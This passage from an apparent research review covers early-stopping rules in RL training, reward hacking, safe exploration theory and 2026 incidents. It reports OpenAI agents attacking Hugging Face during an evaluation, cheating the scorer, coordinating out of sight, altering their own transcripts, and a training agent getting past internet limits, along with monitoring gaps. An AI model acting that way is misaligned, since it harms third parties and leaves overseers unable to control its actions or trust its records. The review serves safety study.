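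Other researchers decide when to stop by comparing several rollouts of the same task. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the learner compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, so it learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) try to identify such groups before they finish. Their model made eight attempts at each simulated household task, with up to 30 actions per attempt. After ten actions, they measured the distance between each pair of attempts as the number of actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the sequence length. Two attempts that differed in one action out of ten had a distance of 0.1. If the average distance was below 0.12, they stopped the whole group and left it out of training. The attempts in such a group have usually either found the same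 solution or got stuck in the same loop.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predict the outcome of each rollout directly. Their program, Precog-RM, converts the agent's actions and the replies it receives into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small network reduces the whole sequence to a single point. The program does the same with completed rollouts of the same task and finds the average point for the successes and for the failures. If an unfinished rollout is at distance $d_s$ from the first and $d_f$ from the second, its estimated chance of success is

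$$\hat{p}=\frac{e^{-d_s}}{e^{-d_s}+e^{-d_f}}$$

With distances of 1 and 3, the chance of success is 0.88. If the threshold is 0.8, the program stops the rollout and gives it the reward for a success. It would also stop a rollout with a chance of success below 0.2 and give it the reward for a failure. Gill and colleagues can also exempt some rollouts in each group, such as 4 of 16, so that the learner always receives some real outcomes.

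*Contextual Early Reward*, or CER, stops every training rollout after a fixed number of turns and scores the unfinished attempt, rather than deciding which rollouts to stop. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Before the Rollout Ends* for agents that fix software bugs. A second language model marks each attempt against weighted criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug and whether it found the relevant code. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the attempt scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, its reward is 4/6, or 0.67. Yao and colleagues prepared the criteria for each task beforehand by comparing earlier attempts whose test results they knew.

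### Savings and final performance

The table compares each method with ordinary training. Each score is the percentage of test tasks that the trained model solved. For ESPO, the score is the average over three sets of maths problems.

| Method | Tasks | Saving during training | Score with early stopping | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | Maths problems | 22% of tokens | 73.2% | 71.2% |
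| Selective Rollout | Simulated household tasks | 10.7% of time | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| Precog-RM, 4 of 16 rollouts always completed | Simulated customer service | 10.1% of computation | 35.6% | 35.0% |
| Precog-RM, any rollout may stop | Simulated customer service | 47.3% of computation | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| CER | Software bugs | 52.7% of tokens | 51.6% | 49.7% |

ESPO provides the best evidence that it matters which rollouts are stopped. Li and colleagues also trained a model while stopping rollouts at random at the same rate. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 42.4 per cent, compared with 46.3 for ESPO and 45.3 for training without early stops. ESPO without the penalty of −1 also scored lower than training without early stops, at 43.7. Using only the regret or only the value estimate in the stopping rule gave a lower score than using both. With a smaller model, ESPO saved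 a smaller share of tokens (13 per cent) but still raised the average score by about two points.

The improvement with Selective Rollout could be due to chance, because Zhai and Wang trained only four pairs of models, and early stopping helped in three and hurt in one. A benefit is plausible, though, because each training update averages over all the rollouts in a batch, including those that contribute nothing, so removing some of those makes the update larger. Zhai and Wang measured updates about 16 per cent larger, which is similar to the effect of raising the learning rate.

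Precog-RM shows the trade-off between saving computation and improving the model most clearly. Before training, the model solved 20.8 per cent of the customer-service tasks. Ordinary training added about 14 points. The version that saved 47.3 per cent of the computation added about 11 points, and a more aggressive version that saved 63 per cent added 7.5. Gill and colleagues describe the less aggressive version as comparable to ordinary training because the difference is within the variation between runs. But each version was run only three times, so a real loss of three points would be hard to rule out.

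It is also unclear how much the exempt rollouts help. The two versions in the table also differ in where they get their examples of success and failure. The first takes them from the current training run, and the second starts with examples that a different model produced earlier. In a fairer comparison, with a threshold of 0.7 and examples from the current run in both cases, exempting 4 of 16 rollouts gave a score of 32.2 per cent, and exempting none gave 32.8.

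The saving for CER counts only the tokens used during training and leaves out the earlier, completed attempts and the work of turning them into criteria. Yao and colleagues also used a version of the method without prepared criteria to help finished models choose between attempts at a task. This version drops any continuation that scores lower than the point it branched from, so it does abandon attempts selectively. With Nemotron 3 Ultra and eight attempts per task, the chosen attempt was correct 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for a random choice and 63.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

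### How often was stopping a mistake?

Li and colleagues counted termination errors by letting the smaller model finish rollouts that ESPO would have stopped, while keeping the extra text out of training. They found that ESPO wrongly stopped 2.7 per cent. Gholipour and colleagues cite this figure and write that no other method in this family quantifies the risk of stopping rollouts that would have succeeded.

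The percentage is ambiguous because Li and colleagues describe it both as a share of all rollouts and as a share of those that would have been correct. If a quarter of all rollouts stop early, the first reading implies that about one stopped rollout in nine would have reached the right answer. On the second reading, the figure is about one in nineteen if half of all rollouts would have been correct.

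By contrast, Zhai and Wang count stopping a group as a mistake only if its rollouts would have ended with different rewards, since the learner could then have learned something from them. In an analysis of recorded rollouts, stopping would have been a mistake for 4 of the 21 groups that met the stopping rule. In all four, the rollouts began by searching the same drawers in the same order and diverged only later. In a later test with new rollouts, the figure was 1 of 20.

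Zhai and Wang count 17 groups as correctly stopped, but in 7 of them all eight attempts would have succeeded. Stopping those groups made up to 56 termination errors in the ordinary sense, where an error is stopping an attempt that would have succeeded. These errors do not harm training, because the learner learns nothing from eight equal rewards. They would matter a great deal if someone were relying on the agent to finish the tasks.

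Precog-RM can wrongly predict either success or failure. When it wrongly predicts success, a failed attempt gets the reward for a success, which can't happen with ESPO's stopping rule. On the customer-service tasks with a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45 per cent of rollouts and predicted 84 per cent of those outcomes correctly, so it was somewhat overconfident. About 7 per cent of all rollouts would have received the wrong reward. With a threshold of 0.8, it was right about only 74 per cent of the rollouts it stopped. On a set of medical diagnosis tasks, its predictions were little better than chance, but its confidence was rarely high enough to stop a rollout.

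CER's nearest equivalent to an error rate is how often its scores disagree with the final test results. When one attempt passed the tests and another failed, the scores ranked them correctly only about 60 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Surprisingly, training on such scores worked at least as well as training on the test results. This may be because an agent that found the bug but didn't finish the repair gets the same zero on the tests as one that browsed unrelated files, whereas the criteria can give them different scores.

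Letting a bad rollout continue is also an error, and ESPO is prone to it when the model is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues point out that such a model keeps drawing its most probable tokens, so its regret stays near zero and ESPO stops the rollout late. Gholipour and colleagues add that early stopping is less suitable for tasks where the reward depends on a late action, as it often does for agents that use tools. In these tasks, an unpromising start is a weaker predictor of the result.

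### Did any of these studies measure safety?

None of the five studies of early stopping reports a measure of harm. Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Zhai and Wang, Gill and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues report scores, accuracy, and the time or computation that training took. There was little harm to measure in their experiments, because simulated robots can't break, a wrong answer to a maths problem hurts nobody, and the agents worked on benchmark tasks with no real customers.

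With real customers, stopping early could cause harm. Suppose an agent is exchanging a customer's order and has already cancelled the old one when the program predicts failure and ends the rollout. The learner receives the reward assigned to a failure, but the customer is left with no order. Something would have to complete or undo the exchange, just as something has to move a robot away from the stairs.

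Shorter trials don't necessarily reduce the total risk, since the learner can run more of them in the same time. If the most dangerous part of a trial comes near the beginning, as it would for a robot that starts beside a stairwell, stopping early could increase the number of falls.

LEAST also treats unfamiliar situations in the opposite way to a cautious learner. As and colleagues' ActSafe adds a penalty for uncertainty, so a robot that doesn't know how far it will drift on the tiles keeps away from the edge. With LEAST, a large error on those tiles lowers the threshold, and the robot is more likely to drive on. Driving on makes sense when only training time is at stake. All these rules depend on a trial's prospects of reward or success, so none of them gives the robot a reason to stop on a dangerous route that looks likely to reach the door.

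## What happens when a dangerous action looks promising?

A dangerous route can look likely to reach the door because it usually does. Suppose the wheeled robot has a safe route that always pays 1 and a shortcut that pays 2 in 99 tries out of 100. In the remaining try, the shortcut destroys the robot, which counts as −1,000. The shortcut's true average is therefore

$$0.99\times 2+0.01\times(-1000)=-8.02$$

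and the robot should never take it.

### A clean record proves little

The robot's first 20 tries all go well with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82. If they do, its estimated value for the shortcut is 2, twice that of the safe route, so it takes the shortcut every time from then on. Its chance of surviving 100 tries is 0.37.

Successful tries give the robot no warning, because each gives a reward of exactly 2. Only a failure would correct the robot's estimate, but a failure destroys the robot. A company with 100 such robots could correct the estimate by pooling their records, but if each robot made 20 tries, the company would lose about 18 of them.

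The shortcut would be worth taking only if it destroyed the robot less than about once in 1,000 tries. The table shows how much evidence a record without accidents provides that the rate is this low. The last column gives the highest accident rate that is still plausible, meaning that any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Clean tries | Chance of getting this far on the shortcut | Estimated value | Highest plausible accident rate |
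|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 2 | 14% |
| 100 | 37% | 2 | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 2 | 1% |
| 3,000 | Less than 1 in 10 trillion | 2 | 0.1% |

It takes about 3,000 tries without an accident to show that a shortcut like this is acceptable, and a robot taking this one would almost certainly be wrecked long before then.

Resets help less than one might expect. Consider a learner in a simulator that uses a common kind of update, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. One accident takes the estimate from 2 to about −98. If the learner still samples the shortcut now and then, 44 tries in a row without an accident bring the estimate back above 1, and the chance of such a run is 0.64. The learner then prefers the shortcut again, much as Lipton and colleagues' learners went back to places where they had died.

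For language models, the way GRPO scales rewards can hide the size of a disaster. The original version subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, suppose 8 rollouts take the safe route and 8 take the shortcut. If all goes well, each shortcut rollout scores +1 and each safe one −1. If one shortcut rollout ends in disaster, with a reward of −1,000, it scores about −3.9, while the other seven score about +0.26 each. A reward of −1,000,000 would also score about −3.9. Groups without a disaster are about twelve times as common as groups with one, so training favours the shortcut, and more data would not change that. Without the division, the −1,000 would outweigh the shortcut's gains.

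### Choosing the highest estimate

The problem gets worse when there are more shortcuts to choose from. If a fleet of robots tries three equally dangerous shortcuts 20 times each, the chance that at least one has no accidents is 99.4 per cent. A learner that picks the route with the highest estimated value will then pick one with no recorded accidents, although the true value of each shortcut is −8.02.

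Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours overestimates, just as picking the lowest makes constrained learners underestimate costs. The bias grows with the number of options. If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. With 1,000 options, it is about 3.2 too high. A learner that searches more widely therefore finds better actions, but it also overestimates the actions it rates highest by a larger amount.

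In ordinary tasks, the learner corrects an overestimate by acting on it. A robot that overrates a slow corridor drives down it, gets a low reward and lowers its estimate. But a route that is only rarely dangerous seldom gives a low reward, so the robot has few chances to correct its estimate. If the danger is a trap, the robot can't escape to try another route after the first bad outcome.

### Stopping rules that spare attractive trials

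Rules that stop unpromising trials don't help here. On the robot's first few tries, LEAST uses a lenient threshold because the shortcut is unfamiliar. After 20 clean tries, the shortcut is familiar but also has the highest estimate in the table. LEAST never sets its threshold above the highest value recorded for that step, so it can't stop the most promising trial recorded so far.

ESPO lets a language model deviate further from its most likely tokens when a rollout looks promising. If the rollout looks promising because of a harmful plan that would earn high reward, ESPO gives the model more freedom to explore that plan.

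Precog-RM could reinforce a dangerous method, because it also stops rollouts that look likely to succeed and gives them the reward for a success. For example, a customer-service agent might solve a billing problem by a method that occasionally wipes the customer's account. If Precog-RM predicts success before the agent reaches the risky step, it ends the rollout there and gives the full reward. No account is wiped, so training provides no evidence against the method. The trained model would then use it on real accounts, where the attempt isn't stopped before the risky step.

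These failures follow from how the rules work, but nobody has measured how often they would occur.

### Learning to do damage well

A learner that rewards its own competence progress can favour harmful skills because they are easy to pick up. Suppose the wheeled robot sets itself goals for a vase on a low table, such as getting it to a chosen spot on the floor. The vase is easy to push, so the robot's first four scores might be −0.9, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5, and its next four −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The sums are −2.8 and −0.6, so the interest is 2.2 divided by 8, or 0.275. Driving around the furniture had an interest of 0.175 in the earlier example, so the robot would favour practising with the vase.

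Once the robot can put a vase wherever it chooses, its scores stop changing and its interest falls to zero. By then it has broken a lot of vases and learned a reliable skill that it may use later if a task rewards it for clearing tables.

Empowerment does not wear off in this way, because a state that gives the agent more control keeps scoring highly. Suppose someone has put a gate across the kitchen doorway to keep the robot away from a toddler. With the gate shut, the robot can reliably reach any of 16 squares within its planning horizon, so its empowerment is 4 bits. With the gate open, it can reach 32 squares, or 5 bits. Opening the gate adds one bit, and the formula has no term for why the gate was there. The same reasoning would apply to an agent on a computer network that finds someone's password.

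Adding the task reward may not help either. If the kitchen is also on the way to the door, the task reward and the empowerment reward both favour opening the gate. A designer could exclude the gate and everything behind it from the state the robot seeks to control, as Ji and colleagues excluded health, but would have to think of the gate first.

### When the reward pays for the harm

In the cases so far, the learner's estimate was wrong or its internal rewards left out the harm. Sometimes the estimate is right, because the task reward is high for something the designer would hate. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a famous example, an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. A more recent agent, assigned to recreate a software package, obtained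 the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

More experience makes this worse, because a loophole with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found in any one trial has a more than 99 per cent chance of being found at least once in 50,000 trials. The ordinary learning rule then makes exploiting it more common, just as it would with a legitimate solution.

The habit may also spread to other tasks. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

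### Pessimism, separate costs and outside review

A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate when it is unsure, so its caution depends heavily on how it measures uncertainty. Eysenbach and colleagues, like As and colleagues in their larger experiments, measured it by whether several networks agreed. After 20 tries without harm, every network has been trained on the same 20 rewards of 2, so they may all predict 2 and the learner would subtract nothing.

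A learner that counts its tries does better. According to the table, an accident rate of 14 per cent is still plausible after 20 clean tries. At that rate the shortcut would be worth about −137, so the learner avoids it. But it can do this calculation only if it already knows that the penalty for an accident is 1,000. It would also reject a harmless shortcut until someone else had made about 3,000 clean tries, because it would never make them itself. And pessimism about the size of a reward doesn't help when the reward is certain and comes from doing harm. The agent that copied the software package could have been unsure only about whether copying it was allowed.

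Separate cost signals deal with that last case, as long as the designer has thought of the harm and can detect it. A cost for leaving the assigned task would have given the copying agent information that its reward lacked. A cost signal helps less with the shortcut, because after 20 tries without an accident the learner estimates the cost as zero, just as it estimates the reward as 2. Even a learner that knew the true cost might take the shortcut. If the limit is one lost robot per hundred trials on average, the shortcut meets it exactly, so a learner that weighs only the reward of 2 and the cost limit can use it every time. The designer would have to set a much stricter limit, and would then have the problem of checking compliance from a record with no accidents.

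A reviewer outside the learner, whether a person or a monitoring program, can stop a trial however good it looks to the learner. Of these replies, only this one could work against a danger for which nobody defined a cost in advance. But a reviewer who has only watched 20 clean crossings of the shortcut has no more evidence than the robot. To do better, the reviewer needs another source of knowledge, such as a check of the floor's condition. The reviewer also needs to be watching, to recognise the danger in time, and to have a working way to stop the trial. In two incidents in 2026, one or more of these was missing.

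### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an evaluation, which measures a model without training it. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

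In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

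The attack looked promising largely because the assigned tasks looked hopeless. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Its agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

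Most of the agents involved had already obtained their hidden codes by cheating. They had read a published description of ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a scorer would check how they got the codes and fail them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not raise their scores. The agents overestimated the value of the attack because of a false belief about the scorer, not because of a run of lucky tries.

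The two reports differ slightly about the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. The second account fits better with the fact that so many agents already had their answers. Its weakness is that there was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

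Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point to the scoring. According to Financiarul, they argue that an agent that admitted failure got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. If success scores 1 and every kind of failure scores 0, an attempt to cheat with a 1 per cent chance of going unnoticed has an expected score of 0.01, while giving up has an expected score of 0. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating, so the argument can describe only what the agents expected. It also doesn't show how much a score matters to an agent in an evaluation, where the result doesn't change the model. Knox says only that the scoring was probably one of the reasons.

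OpenAI is now adding training tasks that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping scored 0.3, by the same arithmetic cheating would have a higher expected score only if its chance of success were above 30 per cent. But a model that thought it had a 20 per cent chance of solving the task honestly would also do better to stop. That could be a termination error, and it would particularly harm an evaluation meant to test whether models can solve very hard problems.

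Rules that abandon hopeless trials exist to save computation, but one might also have prevented much of the trouble, because the agents' trials were going badly before they became dangerous. The rule would have had to act before an agent found the message board and a plan that seemed likely to work, since its estimated chance of success might well have risen at that point.

The message board also had an effect like choosing the highest estimate. The agents were trying many ideas at once, and when one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to join for that reason, and a few tried to stop others from passing on private data.

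### Who ended the attack

Nobody at OpenAI decided to stop the attack while it was at its height. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including those coordinating the rest. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some agents then turned to OpenAI's own internal systems, where a security alert on 19 July led the company to start stopping the evaluation runs. OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day.

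In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's technical account, that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had programs that monitor the models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is likely to be optimistic about the next incident, because OpenAI made it with hindsight and had tuned its monitors on this kind of behaviour.

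Reviewing actions afterwards can also fail, because reviewers depend on records that agents can alter. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7 per cent altered parts of them. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests. In the reasoning they saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but an altered record would also mislead a person who read it.

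### Did training teach the agents to probe?

The behaviour most closely linked to exploration in reinforcement learning came before the attack, in a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI reviewed the run and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

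Some agents may have tried out-of-bounds actions during training and been rewarded for them, making those actions more common in later trials. That would be a textbook case of reward reinforcing harmful behaviour, but it is an inference. OpenAI describes the behaviour as reward hacking but does not show how it first arose, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover training. There is also no suggestion that the model had an intrinsic reward for control or competence. Some agents did collect credentials and access that had no direct use for their own tasks, as an empowerment-seeking agent might, but they could have done so because these are useful for almost any goal.

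Some behaviour in the evaluation itself looks more like exploration. Agents sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn about the scorer. Other agents recruited them for this, often choosing ones with little computing budget left. This trades immediate reward for information, as exploration usually does, but the group got the benefit, and the model itself learned nothing because nobody was training it.

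### The training run of 20 September

The next incident did happen in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives OpenAI's account of it. On 20 September, an agent had to use a set of clues to find out something about the author of a blog post. It had a search tool and a stored copy of the web, but no permission to use the live internet.

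The search tool returned nothing relevant, and direct queries to other search engines failed. The agent guessed that its question came from a known benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy of the web and looked for the answer there. When that also failed, it began to test the limits on its network access and eventually reached an outside public chatbot. It sent a trial question and then 18 more, 14 of which contained clues from the task. In the other four, it asked about ways to reach more of the internet.

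Each time a step failed, the agent took a less legitimate one. That looks like the July pattern on a smaller scale, with a hard question instead of an impossible one, but the reward was different. OpenAI says its "existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". So the agent behaved this way even though the designers had foreseen the harm and did not reward it.

A penalty changes a learner's behaviour only after the learner has received it, and it may take many repetitions to have much effect. If the agent's earlier training had rewarded persistence, a penalty for one form of persistence would have had to work against that training. OpenAI's account doesn't establish any of these possible explanations, but it does show that a correct penalty could not substitute for a barrier during the trial itself.

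Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and that a human reviewer was looking at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

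Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services, and that the monitoring had sometimes underrated the severity of these events. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it had failed to get out. This confused whether a trial was going well with whether it was safe. OpenAI took much longer to notice a separate incident. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal while looking for figures on public spending on medicines, and the company identified this only on 11 August.

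OpenAI abandoned the affected training run for good and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expects to have to pause again. Stopping a whole training run is much blunter than stopping a trial. It prevents further harm from that learner even if no one knows which of its habits are dangerous, but it also discards everything the learner had got right. OpenAI says the delays after July were costly.

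OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (October 2026). Before that, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI was deliberately using dangerous exploration, in a setting where it wanted the agents to succeed. By 23 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

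A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October, bears on how far anyone can rely on outside review as the last defence. It found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

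## Can any exploring agent be guaranteed to avoid disaster?

Better monitoring might have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner, but could not have guaranteed that they would do no harm. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider a much-studied kind of agent, one that is certain to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, under one further assumption, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

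### Optimal in the end

The agent in the theorem lives one long life without resets, and its reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the discounted reward it can expect from now on if it has the history $h_{<t}$ behind it, follows policy $\pi$ and lives in environment $\nu$. Cohen and colleagues scale this so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. The best achievable value is $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

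$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability 1, for every computable }\nu$$

An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. A weak version requires only that the average of the gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent may keep having bad spells forever as long as they become rare.

Both values start from the agent's present history, so a robot at the foot of the stairs counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. Theorists already knew that agents fall into traps when they aim to do as well as was possible from the beginning, which is a stricter standard. The new result is that aiming for the more lenient standard also leads to disaster.

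### Why such an agent has to try everything

Suppose the wheeled robot earns an average reward of 0.7 and has driven at full speed along the edge of the stairwell three times. Imagine a second world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but where a fourth such drive brings a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. This world is absurd, but a program could simulate it, so the robot has to become optimal there too. The robot therefore has to make the fourth drive, because otherwise it would never find out which world it is in, and in the second world it would stay 0.3 below the optimum forever.

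The same argument then applies to the fifth drive and every later one. Cohen and colleagues call the general result the Try Everything Lemma. If a recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up, the agent will carry out every computable plan of finite length from that situation infinitely often.

If each drive has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, the robot's chance of surviving $n$ drives is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

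The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. Either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. For the weak version of optimality, an event counts as accessible only if these opportunities also keep taking up a positive share of the agent's time.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to reach that point, noting that mental hospitals regard even a pen as giving a patient the means of self-destruction. The word is still a little loaded. They concede that it doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself, and it wouldn't suit a robot in a room with a well-fenced stairwell either.

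### Which assumption does the work?

The stated condition, the *No Heaven assumption*, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The proof needs it because a robot that already earned nearly the maximum would lose nothing by ignoring the promise of a reward of 1. The condition is mild, and Cohen and colleagues say that all existing asymptotically optimal agents suffer the same fate without it. One of these, the Thompson sampling agent, repeatedly picks a possible world at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that world were real.

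The result depends much more on the words "every computable environment". The absurd world matters only because the agent isn't allowed to rule it out. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. Few people would call it a mistake that he didn't jump, even though it meant giving up asymptotic optimality.

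The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that begin with enough sound knowledge to rule out such worlds, or guarantees that rely on a safe prior policy, such as SOOPER's. It also gives no time by which the disaster must happen, so it could come long after anyone has stopped using the robot. But it is easier to rule out absurd cases, such as a stairwell that grants unlimited reward, than to know in advance whether an untested route crosses a weak floor.

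An agent can also escape the theorem by weighing worlds by their probability and exploring only when it seems worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 1 from some unknown date onwards, or never. The agent gives a probability of 0.25 to the second action paying already and 0.5 to its never paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try is worth

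$$0.25+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$$

which is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, and the agent never makes one. It might miss a fortune that becomes available at step 101, but it has stopped taking chances. Whether such an agent stops before or after a disaster depends on the probabilities it started with.

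### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing program. It needn't be good at the task, but people have to trust it to avoid whatever they are worried about.

Mentee keeps a probability for each way the world might work and for each policy the mentor might be following. Its rule for asking depends on how much it expects to learn. Let $G_m(t)$ be the information it expects to gain if the mentor takes over at step $t$ for $m$ steps, measured by how far its probabilities would shift. It hands over the next step with probability

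$$\beta_t=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(t-k)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. (Near the start of its life, $k$ can't reach back past the first step.) Lessons of one step have a total weight of 1/2, lessons of two steps 1/6 and lessons of three steps 1/12. All the weights add up to 1, so $\beta_t$ is a valid probability. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and one step with the mentor promises 2 bits, the one-step lesson adds 0.1 to the chance of asking. The terms with $k$ above 0 look back at what a lesson promised a few steps ago, so that a long lesson has a reasonable chance of running to its end.

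When Mentee isn't asking the mentor, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with ordinary discounting, the probability of asking goes to zero and the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Mentee stops asking because it begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee can correctly predict the reward from both the mentor's policy and its own, so it won't choose a worse policy than the mentor's.

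In a test, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 for ever after. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor for about 7 per cent of its steps. The other agents had no mentor to ask, so the test shows the benefit of having a mentor more than the merits of Mentee's rule for asking.

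Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still walk into a trap while exploiting, if it has generalised badly from what it saw. The guarantee would hold even then, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's present position, and a mentor in the same trap could do no better.

They give a good reason for letting the mentor act instead of only vetoing the agent's actions. A dangerous plan may be so complicated and unfamiliar that the mentor would never carry it out but also wouldn't recognise the danger. They think a veto is better when the mentor can recognise every risky action, because it interferes less.

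### Holding the agent to account from the start

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to guarantees that don't count earlier disasters against the agent. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent with no other information can only guess, and under asymptotic optimality it counts as a success even in Hell. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent loses a point at every later step.

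Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn when mistakes are harmless.

The newer algorithm needs *local generalization*, which means that advice from one state is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

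$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

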